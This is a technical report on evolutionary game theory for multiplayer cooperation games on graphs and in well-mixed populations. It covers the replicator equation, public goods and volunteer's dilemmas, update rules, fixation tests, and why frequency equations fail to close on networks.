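# Multiplayer games on graphs: why the replicator equation does not carry over, and how to approximate it

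## Games with many players in a well-mixed population

A multiplayer game on a graph is a mathematical model of cooperation in which individuals occupy the nodes of a network, play games in groups with their neighbours, and copy strategies that do well. Biologists use such models to study microbes that secrete enzymes that help feed the whole colony, and social scientists use them to study people who can contribute to a common good or leave that to others. The models belong to evolutionary game theory, the study of how behaviours spread when each one's success depends on how common the others are. John Maynard Smith and George Price formally founded the field in 1973.

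Most textbook results in the field concern well-mixed populations, which have no network and in which every individual is equally likely to meet every other. For these populations, one differential equation, the replicator equation, predicts how cooperation changes over time in groups of any size. Researchers judge whether a network helps or hinders cooperation by comparing the outcome on the network with this prediction.

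### Strategies, payoffs and the dilemma

A game consists of players, the strategies open to them, and a rule that assigns each player a payoff, a number that stands for money, food or offspring. Suppose d players form a group and each either cooperates or defects. The players are interchangeable, so a player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and on how many of the other d − 1 cooperate. A cooperator with j cooperating co-players earns a_j, and a defector with j cooperating co-players earns b_j. Since j runs from 0 to d − 1, these 2d payoffs describe the game completely.

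In *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006) call such a game a social dilemma if groups of cooperators do better than groups of defectors, but defectors do better than cooperators within any mixed group. In a group with k cooperators, each cooperator has k − 1 cooperating co-players and each defector has k, so the two conditions are a_(d−1) > b_0 and b_k > a_(k−1).

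The second condition compares two people in the same group. Evolution in a well-mixed population depends instead on the difference between what one individual would earn from cooperating and from defecting with the same co-players. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) calls this difference, a_j − b_j, the gain from switching. The two comparisons can give opposite results. A farmer who repairs a shared dyke is worse off than the neighbour who watched, but may still be better off than if the dyke had stayed broken.

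### The replicator equation

Nobody in these models has to reason about the game. Individuals carry a strategy, by inheritance or by habit, and strategies with higher payoffs leave more offspring or attract more imitators. Let x be the fraction of the population that cooperates, and let π_C and π_D be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The average over everyone is then π = xπ_C + (1 − x)π_D. Under the replicator equation the share of cooperators grows in proportion to their advantage over that average:

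dx/dt = x(π_C − π) = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D)

The second form follows from the first because π_C − π equals (1 − x)(π_C − π_D). When both strategies are present, x(1 − x) is positive, so cooperation spreads if π_C > π_D and declines if π_C < π_D. Because the equation contains no mutation, a strategy that has vanished cannot return, so x = 0 and x = 1 are equilibria in every game. Any other equilibrium is an interior frequency x* at which cooperators and defectors earn the same payoff. It is stable if cooperators earn more than defectors just below x* and less just above it. If the reverse holds, the equilibrium is unstable and x* is a tipping point.

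The average payoffs still have to come from the payoff list. Take a large population and let a focal player's d − 1 co-players be random draws from it. Each co-player is a cooperator with probability x, whatever the others are. The probability that a particular j of them cooperate and the rest defect is x^j (1 − x)^(d−1−j), and there are C(d−1, j) ways to choose which j, where C(d−1, j) is the binomial coefficient. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives

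π_C = Σ C(d−1, j) x^j (1 − x)^(d−1−j) a_j

with the sum running over j from 0 to d − 1, and the same expression with b_j for π_D. Subtracting one from the other yields the quantity that drives the replicator equation:

g(x) = π_C − π_D = Σ C(d−1, j) x^j (1 − x)^(d−1−j) (a_j − b_j)

For three players this is (1 − x)²(a_0 − b_0) + 2x(1 − x)(a_1 − b_1) + x²(a_2 − b_2).

### How many equilibria a game can have

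Every term in g(x) is a product of j factors x and d − 1 − j factors (1 − x). Each term is thus a polynomial of degree d − 1, and their sum has degree d − 1 at most, or less if the leading terms cancel. A polynomial of that degree has no more than d − 1 roots, unless it is zero everywhere. With two players g(x) is a straight line, which can cross zero only once, at

x* = (b_0 − a_0) / (a_1 − a_0 − b_1 + b_0)

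if that value lies between 0 and 1. With d players there can be up to d − 1 interior equilibria, as Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, spell out. For n strategies instead of two they find a maximum of (d − 1)^(n−1). Stable and unstable crossings alternate along the line from 0 to 1, so about half of the interior equilibria can be stable.

Three players are enough to see something new. Suppose a project needs two contributors out of three. Every cooperator pays c whether or not the project succeeds, and everyone receives b if it does. A player's cooperation changes the outcome only when exactly one of the two others cooperates, so the gains from switching are −c, b − c and −c, and

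g(x) = 2x(1 − x)b − c

If b = 4c, the roots are about 0.15 and 0.85. A population that starts with fewer than 15% cooperators loses them all, and one that starts above 15% settles at 85%. No two-player game with two strategies behaves like this. The roots exist only if b is at least 2c, because 2x(1 − x) never exceeds one half. When b is lower, cooperation dies out from any starting point.

Groups of more than five players can lead to polynomials of degree above four, which have no general closed-form solution. Peña and colleagues show how to learn about the equilibria from the signs of the gains from switching, without solving the polynomial. They list the gains in order, from a_0 − b_0 to a_(d−1) − b_(d−1), and count the sign changes, skipping zeros. The number of interior equilibria, counted with multiplicity, equals the number of sign changes or is smaller by an even number. The first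 nonzero gain determines whether rare cooperators die out, so x = 0 is stable if it is negative. The last nonzero gain does the same for rare defectors, so x = 1 is stable if it is positive. In the three-player project the signs are minus, plus, minus, which allows two interior equilibria or none, depending on whether the maximum of g(x) lies above zero.

Random games seldom have the largest possible number of equilibria. Gokhale and Traulsen drew payoffs from a uniform distribution and found that the share of games that reach this maximum shrinks as players or strategies increase. Their review *Evolutionary multiplayer games* (2014) reports that, for three players and two strategies, the probability of two interior equilibria is exactly 61/450, or about 14%. Duong and Han (2014) proved in *On the expected number of equilibria in a multi-player multi-strategy evolutionary game* that, with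 two strategies and normally distributed payoffs, the probability of reaching the maximum tends to zero as d grows.

Random payoffs are a poor model of real public goods, though. In most multiplayer games studied, the gains change sign at most twice, so in practice there are one or two interior equilibria, even in large groups.

### The linear public goods game

In the standard model of a common pool, each cooperator pays c into it. The pool grows by a synergy factor r, and all d members of the group receive equal shares, contributors or not. A defector with j cooperating co-players earns b_j = rcj/d. A cooperator in the same company adds one contribution and pays for it, which gives a_j = rc(j + 1)/d − c. The gain from switching is

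a_j − b_j = c(r/d − 1)

and j has dropped out. A contributor gets back r/d of each unit paid in, however many others contribute.

With d = 5 and r = 4, five cooperators earn 3c each and five defectors earn nothing, so the group does best if everyone contributes. But a player whose four co-players all cooperate earns 3.2c by defecting and 3c by cooperating, and one whose co-players all defect earns nothing by defecting and loses 0.2c by cooperating. The gain from cooperating is −0.2c however many of the others cooperate.

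Because the gain is constant, it factors out of the sum over binomial probabilities, which add up to one, so g(x) = c(r/d − 1). In the exact solution of the replicator equation, the ratio of cooperators to defectors, x/(1 − x), changes exponentially at the rate c(r/d − 1). There is no interior equilibrium when r ≠ d. If r is below d, cooperation disappears from any starting frequency below 1, and if r is above d, it takes over from any starting frequency above 0. The critical synergy factor in a well-mixed population is therefore r* = d. For r between 1 and d, the population ends up with no contributors, even though everyone contributing would be best for all.

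In every mixed group, defectors earn c more than cooperators, even when r exceeds d. Cooperation still takes over in that case because contributing raises a cooperator's own payoff, and the replicator equation compares the strategies' average payoffs over all groups.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Many goods do not grow with each contribution. For example, one call is enough to bring an ambulance. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modelled this situation as a game and linked it to the diffusion of responsibility, in which each bystander leaves the helping to someone else. Volunteering lowers a player's payoff by c, and one volunteer secures a benefit b > c for everyone in the group. A cooperator therefore always earns a_j = b − c. A defector earns b_j = b if at least one co-player volunteers (j ≥ 1), and b_0 = 0 otherwise.

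*Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) points out that the volunteer's dilemma cannot be written as a sum of two-player games. In such a sum, a player's payoff changes by the same amount with each additional cooperator, but a defector's payoff in the volunteer's dilemma rises with the first volunteer and then stays constant.

The gain from switching is b − c when nobody else volunteers and −c otherwise. The chance that none of d − 1 random co-players volunteers is (1 − x)^(d−1), so

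g(x) = b(1 − x)^(d−1) − c

Volunteering pays if the benefit, times the chance of being the only one to provide it, exceeds the cost. That chance falls steadily as x rises. Setting g(x) to zero gives the single interior equilibrium

x* = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(d−1))

which is stable, because g(x) is positive below it and negative above it. Unlike the linear game, the volunteer's dilemma keeps some cooperators at every group size.

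With b = 2c, half the population volunteers when d = 2, but only about 16% when d = 5. The larger group has more potential volunteers, but each is so much less likely to volunteer that the chance of having at least one falls from 75% to 58%. This chance approaches 50% as d grows.

Everyone's average payoff at the equilibrium is b − c, the same as a player gets by volunteering every time. For d = 5 and b = 2c, this payoff is c, whereas a population with 44% volunteers would average about 1.45c. Selection does not take the population to 44%, because defectors earn more than volunteers when the share of volunteers is above 16%.

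In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) ran a laboratory experiment with the same ratio of benefit to cost. One subject could steal 50 monetary units from each of two or five others. Any victim could then pay 25 to have the money returned to all of them. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, which comes close to random matching. In theory a victim should intervene with probability 0.50 with two victims and 0.16 with five, and the observed rates were 0.47 and 0.24.

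Individuals intervened less often in larger groups, as the model implies, but the decline was smaller than it implies. This explains why the chance that anyone intervened did not drop as predicted. If victims act independently at the observed rates, at least one intervenes about 72% of the time in pairs and about 75% of the time in groups of five. The formula describes the direction of the group-size effect on individuals well, but it predicts how often the good is provided less reliably, at least for human subjects.

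### Synergy and discounting

Many cases lie between a good that grows evenly with each contribution and a good that one person supplies completely. For example, when yeast cells secrete a digestive enzyme, the first producer may save the others from starving, and later ones add less and less. Hauert and colleagues cover such cases with a single parameter, v. The first cooperator provides a benefit b, split equally among the d group members. The second adds v times as much, the third v² times as much, and so on. (They call this factor w, which more often denotes the strength of selection.) Benefits are discounted if v is below 1 and synergistic if v is above 1. Each cooperator has c subtracted from its payoff.

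A player who joins j other cooperators therefore gains (b/d)v^j − c by cooperating. Averaging v^j over the binomial distribution gives (1 − x + vx)^(d−1), by the binomial theorem, and so

g(x) = (b/d)(1 − x + vx)^(d−1) − c

x* = [1 − (cd/b)^(1/(d−1))] / (1 − v)

Both earlier games belong to this family. With v = 1 and b = rc, g(x) reduces to the constant c(r/d − 1) of the linear public goods game. With v = 0, only the first cooperator adds a benefit, and the game is a volunteer's dilemma in which each member's benefit is b/d.

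At most one interior equilibrium exists, whatever the group size, because the gains steadily rise with j, steadily fall, or stay constant. The outcome then depends only on the signs of g(0) = b/d − c and g(1) = (b/d)v^(d−1) − c.

| Condition | Outcome | Two-player counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| cd/b is above both 1 and v^(d−1) | Defection takes over | Prisoner's dilemma |
| cd/b is below 1 and above v^(d−1) | Stable mixture at x* | Snowdrift game |
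| cd/b is below both 1 and v^(d−1) | Cooperation takes over | By-product mutualism |
| cd/b is above 1 and below v^(d−1) | Either strategy takes over, depending on whether x starts above or below x* | Coordination game |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, while in by-product mutualism, helping leaves the helper better off. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would rather the other shovelled, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In a coordination game, each player does best by doing what the partner does.

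Small departures from linearity can change the outcome. In groups of five with b = 4c, the linear game ends in universal defection. If each further cooperator adds 10% more than the last (v = 1.1), universal cooperation also becomes stable, and the population reaches it whenever more than 57% cooperate at the start. With b = 6c, the linear game ends in universal cooperation, but if each further cooperator adds 10% less than the last (v = 0.9), the share of cooperators settles at 45%.

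The dynamics become more complicated again when the gains change direction, and the three-player project is the simplest example. Hauert and colleagues let defectors compete with one another for the benefit and found a second interior equilibrium even in groups of three. Peña and colleagues show that S-shaped benefits, which first accelerate and then saturate, also allow two interior equilibria.

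### The assumption behind the solutions

All these results depend on the binomial formula for the number of cooperating co-players. The formula holds only if co-players are independent draws from x, which requires two separate conditions. Cooperators and defectors must be equally likely to meet a cooperator, and one co-player's strategy must give no information about another's.

When payoffs are linear in j, the second condition is not needed, because π_C and π_D depend only on the average number of cooperating co-players. Nonlinear payoffs require the whole distribution of j. In the volunteer's dilemma, for instance, the difference between π_C and π_D depends on the probability that all d − 1 co-players defect.

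In a finite population, the assumption of independent draws holds only approximately, because co-players are drawn without replacement and the number playing each strategy follows a hypergeometric rather than a binomial distribution. Random grouping also simplifies games in which players have different roles, as when some lionesses flush out prey and others lie in ambush. Gokhale and Traulsen note that one can average the payoffs of such a game into a single list of a_j and b_j if groups form at random, but not in a structured population. On a graph, where individuals copy strategies from the neighbours they play with, the draws are also no longer independent.

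## Choosing the groups, the update rule and the measure of success

In a large well-mixed population, the payoffs and the share of cooperators are enough to predict how the population will change. A model on a graph also needs a rule for who plays with whom, a rule for who copies whom, and a definition of success. Two papers on the same game and graph can report different thresholds because these choices differ.

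### Who plays together

Hauert and McAvoy (2024) show in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* that average payoffs in a well-mixed population are the same, up to a constant factor, whether groups form at random or every individual hosts a game and invites others. On a graph, however, payoffs do depend on how groups form.

Suppose five households, numbered 1 to 5, live in a row, and each is a neighbour only of the households next door. Households 1 and 2 cooperate and the other three defect. They play the linear public goods game with c = 1 and r = 2.4.

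The simplest convention gives every node a single game with its neighbours, so that d = k + 1. Peña and colleagues use it for regular graphs, where all nodes have the same degree. In household 3's game with households 2 and 4, only household 2 contributes, so household 3 receives 2.4/3 = 0.8. The mathematics stays manageable because payoffs depend only on a node and its direct neighbours. The accounting is a little odd, however, because household 2 pays for one contribution but counts as a contributor in three games, its own and those of households 1 and 3.

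In the more common convention, every node organises a game in which all its neighbours take part and collect payoffs. A node with k neighbours then plays k + 1 games, and a cooperator normally pays c in each. *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2026) uses this convention. Household 4 earns nothing in its own game, because households 3, 4 and 5 all defect. But it earns 0.8 in the game that household 3 organises, because household 2 contributes to that game, so its payoff now depends on a household two steps away.

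| Household | Strategy | Own game only | All games, summed | All games, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Cooperates | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Defects | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Defects | 0 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| 5 | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A modeller can also specify the groups directly with a hypergraph, whose links, called hyperedges, can each join any number of individuals. An individual's hyperdegree h is the number of groups it belongs to. A bipartite graph holds the same information, with one set of nodes for individuals, another for groups, and a link for each membership. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026) studies the regular case, in which all groups have the same size and everyone belongs to the same number of them.

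### What an ordinary graph assumes about groups

Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, argue that modellers should start from the groups, because an ordinary graph brings in assumptions that few papers state. If every node organises a game, there are as many games as players, and group sizes vary as much as the number of games per player. Real groups often differ from this. In science, for example, the number of papers per author follows a power law, with a few very prolific authors, while the number of authors per paper generally follows an exponential distribution. Games that neighbours organise also share many members, whether or not the modeller wants this overlap.

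Another assumption is that individuals copy only their neighbours. Household 4 can therefore never copy household 2, even though they play together in the game that household 3 organises. In Peña and Rochat's alternative, individuals can copy anyone with whom they share a group. The modeller can give more weight to people with whom they share several groups, as Sheng and colleagues later did, or to people with whom they share small ones.

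To test whether this matters, Peña and Rochat simulated the linear public goods game and changed only who could copy whom, leaving the groups as they were. On rings, letting individuals copy all their co-players raised cooperation slightly. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many neighbours, the same change reduced cooperation so much that the advantage of these networks disappeared.

A star graph, with one hub and many leaves, helps explain the result. If leaves can copy only the hub, a successful cooperating hub converts its leaves, and each convert raises the hub's payoff. But all the leaves play together in the hub's game, and if they can copy one another, defection can spread from leaf to leaf without passing through the hub. Peña and Rochat conclude that the boost to cooperation in earlier simulations on scale-free networks came mainly from the restriction on copying.

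With bipartite graphs they could also separate variation in the number of games each individual plays from variation in group size, which always go together on an ordinary graph. Cooperation rose when some individuals played many more games than others. When some groups were much larger than others, it rose at low synergy factors and fell at high ones.

All these simulations used linear payoffs. Peña and Rochat expect group size to matter more in nonlinear games, and overlap between groups to help less in games that resemble the snowdrift game. An ordinary graph is still a sensible choice where real groups form around individuals, as when a microbe's enzyme reaches only the cells next to it.

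### Summing or averaging payoffs

When an individual plays several games, the payoffs must be combined into a total or an average that others can compare with their own. If everyone plays the same number of games, averaging divides all payoffs by that number, which leaves weak-selection thresholds unchanged. If degrees differ, the choice between total and average can determine who has the higher payoff. For example, household 1 plays two games and household 3 plays three. Household 1 has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.8, but household 3 has the higher total, 2.4 against 2.0.

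In *Spatial public goods games on any population structure*, an earlier version of the same work, Wang and Su (2024) consider sums more realistic than averages because income from different groups adds up. They use averages mainly to put individuals with different degrees on the same scale. For a network of 29 seventh-grade students in Australia, they computed a critical synergy factor of 22.37 with averages and 19.45 with sums when individuals compare themselves with one neighbour. When neighbours compete for a vacated place, the two values are almost the same, 16.63 with averages and 16.67 with sums.

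The effect can be much larger. For two large stars joined at their hubs, with neighbours competing for vacated places, the critical synergy factor is about 1.82 with averages and 1 with sums.

The modeller must also decide whether a cooperator pays the cost c in every game or splits a single c among all its games. Peña and Rochat report that in earlier simulations, scale-free networks helped cooperation moderately when cooperators paid c in every game, and far more when they split it.

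### One step of copying

Under pairwise comparison, a random individual i picks a random neighbour j and copies j's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−w(π_j − π_i)))

where w is the strength of selection. This probability is one half if the two earn the same, and higher if j earns more. Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place. Each neighbour wins with a probability proportional to its fitness, often defined as exp(wπ). *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* also interprets the rule as social learning, in which an individual drops its strategy and chooses among those of its neighbours in proportion to their success. Its own payoff plays no part.

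Household 3 is a defector between a cooperator, household 2, and another defector, household 4. With summed payoffs, household 2 earns 1.8 and household 3 earns 2.4. Under pairwise comparison with w = 0.1, household 3 picks household 2 half of the time and then copies it with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.06)), or about 0.485. Picking household 4 changes nothing, because both defect. Household 3 therefore becomes a cooperator with probability 0.243, slightly less than the 0.25 that would apply if payoffs had no influence.

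Under death-birth updating, households 2 and 4 compete for household 3's place. Household 2, the cooperator, earns 1.8 and household 4 earns 0.8, so household 2 wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.1)), or about 0.525, compared with 0.5 if payoffs had no influence. So the same payoffs that hinder cooperation at this place under pairwise comparison help it under death-birth updating.

Under pairwise comparison, a node competes with its own neighbour. A defector next to a cooperator has just benefited from that cooperator's contributions, so it often has the higher payoff. Under death-birth updating, the competitors are neighbours of the same node and may be two steps apart. In the row, the competing defector is further from the cooperators and benefits less from them. This difference affects the threshold r*. On a large square lattice with four neighbours per node and overlapping games, Wang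 and Su find r* = 5 under pairwise comparison, the same as in well-mixed groups of five, but about 3.57 under death-birth updating.

Under birth-death updating, an individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, point out that cooperation may succeed in structured populations under death-birth updating but never does under birth-death updating, although the two rules differ only in which event comes first. In overlapping public goods games, however, Wang and Su find that cooperation can succeed under all three rules, because payoffs already reach second neighbours.

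The name of a rule may also leave unclear where payoffs act. In the usual death-birth rule, individuals die at random and success affects who fills the empty place. Alternatively, unsuccessful individuals could die more often and their places could be filled at random. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* finds that, under this alternative, graph structure has no effect on which strategy weak selection favours in two-player games if all nodes have the same total link weight.

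Death-birth updating suits organisms that compete for space, while pairwise comparison suits people who compare their own success with someone else's. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) note in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* that pairwise comparison also takes less computation to simulate, because each step needs only two payoffs.

### How strongly payoffs influence copying

In an infinite well-mixed population, the strength of selection affects only the speed of change. Hauert and McAvoy show that pairwise comparison leads to

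dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(w(π_C − π_D)/2)

which has the same equilibria as the replicator equation, with the same stability, for every positive w. When w is small, it becomes the replicator equation itself, with time running at a different rate.

On a graph, w can change the outcome. Wang, Li and Szolnoki illustrate this with a two-player prisoner's dilemma on a 100 × 100 lattice under death-birth updating. With w = 0.01, strategies spread almost at random until one took over, whereas with w = 0.1, cooperators and defectors coexisted in fluctuating proportions.

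Most mathematical results concern weak selection, the limit in which w approaches zero. Copying is then almost random, with a slight bias towards higher payoffs, and researchers can treat that bias as a small correction to a process they understand fully. Wang and Su also defend the assumption by arguing that many things besides the game affect an individual's success. But convenience is a large part of the assumption's appeal, because there is no efficient general method for stronger selection.

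A value of w is hard to interpret by itself, because multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying w by ten. Chance also matters less in larger populations, so Hauert and McAvoy judge the strength of selection by wN, where N is the population size. The approximations on graphs by Peña and colleagues require wk to be far below 1, where k is the degree. A paper should therefore report the payoffs, the population size and the degree along with w.

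### What counts as success

Without mutation, a finite population eventually consists of only cooperators or only defectors. Let ρ_C be the fixation probability of a single cooperator among defectors, and ρ_D that of a single defector among cooperators. If payoffs have no influence, both equal 1/N when averaged over all starting places, although on a graph with unequal degrees a mutant's chances depend on where it starts.

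Researchers use two tests. The first is whether ρ_C exceeds 1/N, which means that selection helps a lone cooperator to take over. The second is whether ρ_C exceeds ρ_D, which means that cooperators replace defectors more easily than the reverse. Hauert and McAvoy call a strategy "advantageous" if it passes the first test and "favored" if it passes the second. Others, including Wang and Su, say that selection favors cooperation when ρ_C exceeds 1/N, so "favored" can refer to either test.

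In a large well-mixed population under weak selection, both tests depend on g(x), the difference between the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. Cooperation passes the comparison test if the integral of g(x) from 0 to 1 is positive, and the 1/N test if the integral of (1 − x)g(x) over the same range is positive. The comparison test gives every frequency equal weight because a takeover by cooperators and a takeover by defectors cross the same frequencies in opposite directions. The 1/N test depends only on the chance that a single cooperator takes over. Most such attempts fail early, so the test gives more weight to payoffs when cooperators are rare.

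Inserting the binomial sum for g(x) gives the conditions that Gokhale and Traulsen report:

ρ_C > ρ_D if Σ (a_j − b_j) > 0

ρ_C > 1/N if Σ (d − j)(a_j − b_j) > 0

In the linear public goods game, the gain from switching, a_j − b_j, is the same for every j, so the weights make no difference and the tests agree. In a nonlinear game, the gain can be positive for some j and negative for others, in which case the result depends on the weights. In the volunteer's dilemma, the comparison test requires b > dc, but the 1/N test requires only b > c(d + 1)/2. With five players and b = 4c, a lone volunteer takes over with probability greater than 1/N, but a lone defector is even more likely to take over.

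Cooperation can also fail the 1/N test but pass the comparison test. Hauert and McAvoy study a public good whose synergy factor rises steadily with the number of contributors, which creates a tipping point x*. Cooperation passes the 1/N test if x* is below one third, and the comparison test if x* is below one half. If x* is 0.4, a lone cooperator takes over the population with probability below 1/N, but a lone defector is even less likely to take over. On hypergraphs, Sheng and colleagues likewise find that the two tests agree for games that reduce to sums of two-player games and differ for nonlinear ones.

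A third measure is the long-run frequency of cooperation. If mutations are so rare that each mutant's line dies out or takes over before the next mutant appears, the population switches between full defection and full cooperation. It leaves full defection at a rate proportional to ρ_C and returns at a rate proportional to ρ_D, so it spends a fraction ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D) of its time in full cooperation. This fraction exceeds one half exactly when ρ_C > ρ_D.

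In simulations, researchers often report the average share of cooperators after many steps instead. Very different outcomes can produce the same average. In Peña and Rochat's simulations, when everyone played equally many games, intermediate averages mostly meant that cooperators and defectors coexisted. When some individuals played far more games than others, nearly every run ended in full cooperation or full defection, so the average mostly reflected how often each occurred.

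The models in this section combine these choices in different ways:

| Work | Groups | Payoffs | Copying | Selection | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peña and Rochat | Overlapping games or bipartite graph | Summed | Comparison with one neighbour, copying only if it earned more | Not weak | Average share of cooperators, starting from 50% |
| Peña and colleagues | One game per node | From one game | Death-birth | Weak | ρ_C > ρ_D |
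| Wang and Su | Overlapping games | Averaged or summed | Pairwise comparison, death-birth or birth-death | Weak | ρ_C > 1/N |
| Sheng and colleagues | Regular hypergraph | Summed | Death-birth, weighted by shared groups | Weak | Mainly ρ_C > 1/N |

A threshold on a graph should also be compared with the well-mixed threshold for the same test. For the volunteer's dilemma on a large cycle, where every node has two neighbours and groups have three members, Peña and colleagues find that ρ_C exceeds ρ_D if b > 2c. In a large well-mixed population, the same test requires b > 3c, so the cycle helps cooperation. But the well-mixed threshold for the 1/N test is b > 2c, and using it as the baseline would wrongly suggest that the cycle makes no difference.

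## Why the frequency equation does not close on a graph

In a large well-mixed population, pairwise comparison leads to an equation for the share of cooperators, x, that depends only on x and the payoffs. This equation is closed, meaning that the current value of x is enough to calculate x at any later time. On a graph, the same copying rule gives an equation that also depends on where the cooperators are.

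### Links between cooperators and defectors

Let s_i be 1 if node i cooperates and 0 if it defects, so that x is the average of s_i over all N nodes. Suppose every node has k neighbours. If a random node picks a random neighbour with the same strategy, x stays the same, so only links between a cooperator and a defector can change it.

Take one such link, and let π_C and π_D be the payoffs of the two individuals at its ends. With probability 1/(Nk), the defector is the one who considers copying the cooperator, and with the same probability it is the other way round. The defector switches with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w(π_C − π_D))), which raises x by 1/N. The cooperator switches with probability 1/(1 + exp(w(π_C − π_D))), which lowers x by 1/N. The first probability minus the second is tanh(w(π_C − π_D)/2). If one unit of time contains N steps, the expected rate of change is

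dx/dt = (1/(Nk)) Σ tanh(w(π_C − π_D)/2)

where the sum runs over all links between a cooperator and a defector.

If every player is linked to every other, N²x(1 − x) links join a cooperator to a defector. All cooperators earn nearly the same payoff as one another, and so do all defectors. The sum then reduces to the well-mixed equation. On a sparse graph, x does not determine the number of links between cooperators and defectors or the payoffs of the players they join.

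For example, let eight households live around a circular road, so that each has two neighbours. Each household plays the donation game with both of them. In this two-player game, a cooperator pays c to give the other player b. Four households cooperate (C) and four defect (D). With b = 3c and weak selection, the arrangement alone decides how fast cooperation declines at the start:

| Arrangement around the road | Links between C and D | Initial dx/dt |
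|---|---|---|
| CCCCDDDD | 2 | −0.125wc |
| CCDDCCDD | 4 | −0.25wc |
| CCCDCDDD | 4 | −0.625wc |
| CDCDCDCD | 8 | −2wc |

All four arrangements have x = 0.5, but cooperation declines sixteen times as fast in the last as in the first. CCDDCCDD and CCCDCDDD have the same number of links of each kind, but cooperation declines two and a half times as fast in CCCDCDDD, where one defector has two cooperators as neighbours and receives b from both. An equation for x therefore requires more than a count of neighbouring pairs.

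### From pairs to triples and beyond

One could try to repair the equation by adding a second one for the pairs. Let p_CC be the probability that a random node and a random neighbour both cooperate, and p_CD the probability that the first cooperates and the second defects. For three nodes along a path, define p_CDC and p_CCD in the same way. Even if payoffs have no influence (w = 0), the pairs change at the rate

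dp_CC/dt = [p_CD + (k − 1)(p_CDC − p_CCD)] / k

The first term covers defectors who copy the cooperator at the other end of the link. The second term covers two events that involve a third node. A defector next to one cooperator can copy another cooperator, which creates a cooperating pair, or a member of a cooperating pair can copy a defector outside it, which destroys the pair. An equation for triples would likewise involve a fourth node, and on an infinite graph this chain of equations never ends.

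Without selection, copying only replaces one variable by another, so the average of s_i s_j changes at a rate that depends on the averages of other pairs, including pairs that are not neighbours. The equations for all N(N − 1)/2 pairs therefore form a closed linear system. So do the equations for all sets of up to three nodes, or up to four.

Under selection, the probability of copying depends on both individuals' payoffs, which depend on their neighbours' strategies. The equations for pairs therefore involve products of three or more variables, and the equations for those products involve still larger ones. On a finite graph, the chain stops only at the product of all N variables. There are then 2^N − 1 averages to track, which hold as much information as the probability of every possible arrangement. Pair approximation stops the chain early by estimating triples from pairs.

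### Multiplying out the payoffs

Weak selection makes exact progress possible because the first-order effect of payoffs is an average over the process without selection, for which the equations do close. Wang, Li and Szolnoki give the resulting condition for pairwise comparison. If all nodes have the same degree, a lone cooperator takes over with probability above 1/N if

Σ ⟨(s_i − s_j)(π_i − π_j)⟩ > 0

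where the sum runs over all links and the angle brackets denote an average over the arrangements that arise without selection. The average itself does not depend on the game. The difficulty of a game thus depends on how many different variables stand together in one product once the brackets are multiplied out.

In the donation game, node i's payoff is b times the sum of its neighbours' variables, minus kcs_i. Because this is a sum of single variables, multiplying it by s_i − s_j gives products of at most two variables, so pairs are enough. The squared term s_i² reduces to s_i because s_i is always 0 or 1.

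A general two-player game has four payoffs, and node i earns from neighbour l

b_0 + (a_0 − b_0)s_i + (b_1 − b_0)s_l + (a_1 − a_0 − b_1 + b_0)s_i s_l

The last term disappears only if the gain from switching is the same whether or not the partner cooperates, as in the donation game. In the snowdrift game or a coordination game, the term remains, and multiplying it by s_j gives the triple product s_i s_j s_l.

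For the comparison test, ρ_C > ρ_D, the chances that pairs of nodes agree are still enough in any two-player game with two strategies. With only two strategies, either all three nodes in a triple agree or exactly one pair does, so the chance that all three agree follows from the chances for the three pairs. Because the test treats the two strategies alike, all three are cooperators in half of these cases. With more strategies, three nodes can all differ, so the formula for n strategies in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) contains terms for three nodes at once.

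### Payoffs that depend on whole groups

The same expansion works for larger groups. Allen, Khwaja and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear social evolution and the emergence of collective action*, write the effect of any social behaviour on an individual as a sum over sets of individuals. Each set contributes its own coefficient only when all its members have the trait. The effect determines these coefficients uniquely.

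In the simplest example, a group of m individuals can help a target, which receives b only if all of them contribute, so the benefit is b·s_1·s_2·…·s_m. If each contributor pays c/m regardless of what the others do, each cost depends on only one variable. If the members first sense whether enough others are ready, as some bacteria do, and pay only when the action will succeed, the cost is also a product of all m variables.

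For the games in this report, the coefficients follow directly from the payoff list. A defector with j cooperating co-players earns

b_j = b_0 + jΔ_1 + C(j, 2)Δ_2 + C(j, 3)Δ_3 + …

where Δ_1 = b_1 − b_0, Δ_2 = b_2 − 2b_1 + b_0, and each further Δ_m is the next repeated difference of the list. The binomial coefficient C(j, m) counts the sets of m co-players in which everybody cooperates. It therefore equals the sum, over all sets of m co-players, of the product of their variables. So Δ_m is the coefficient of every product of m co-players. For a defector in a group of five, the coefficients are:

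| Game | One co-player | Two | Three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear public goods game | rc/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted public good, v = 0.9 | 0.2b | −0.02b | 0.002b | −0.0002b |
| Benefit b if at least two contribute | 0 | b | −2b | 3b |
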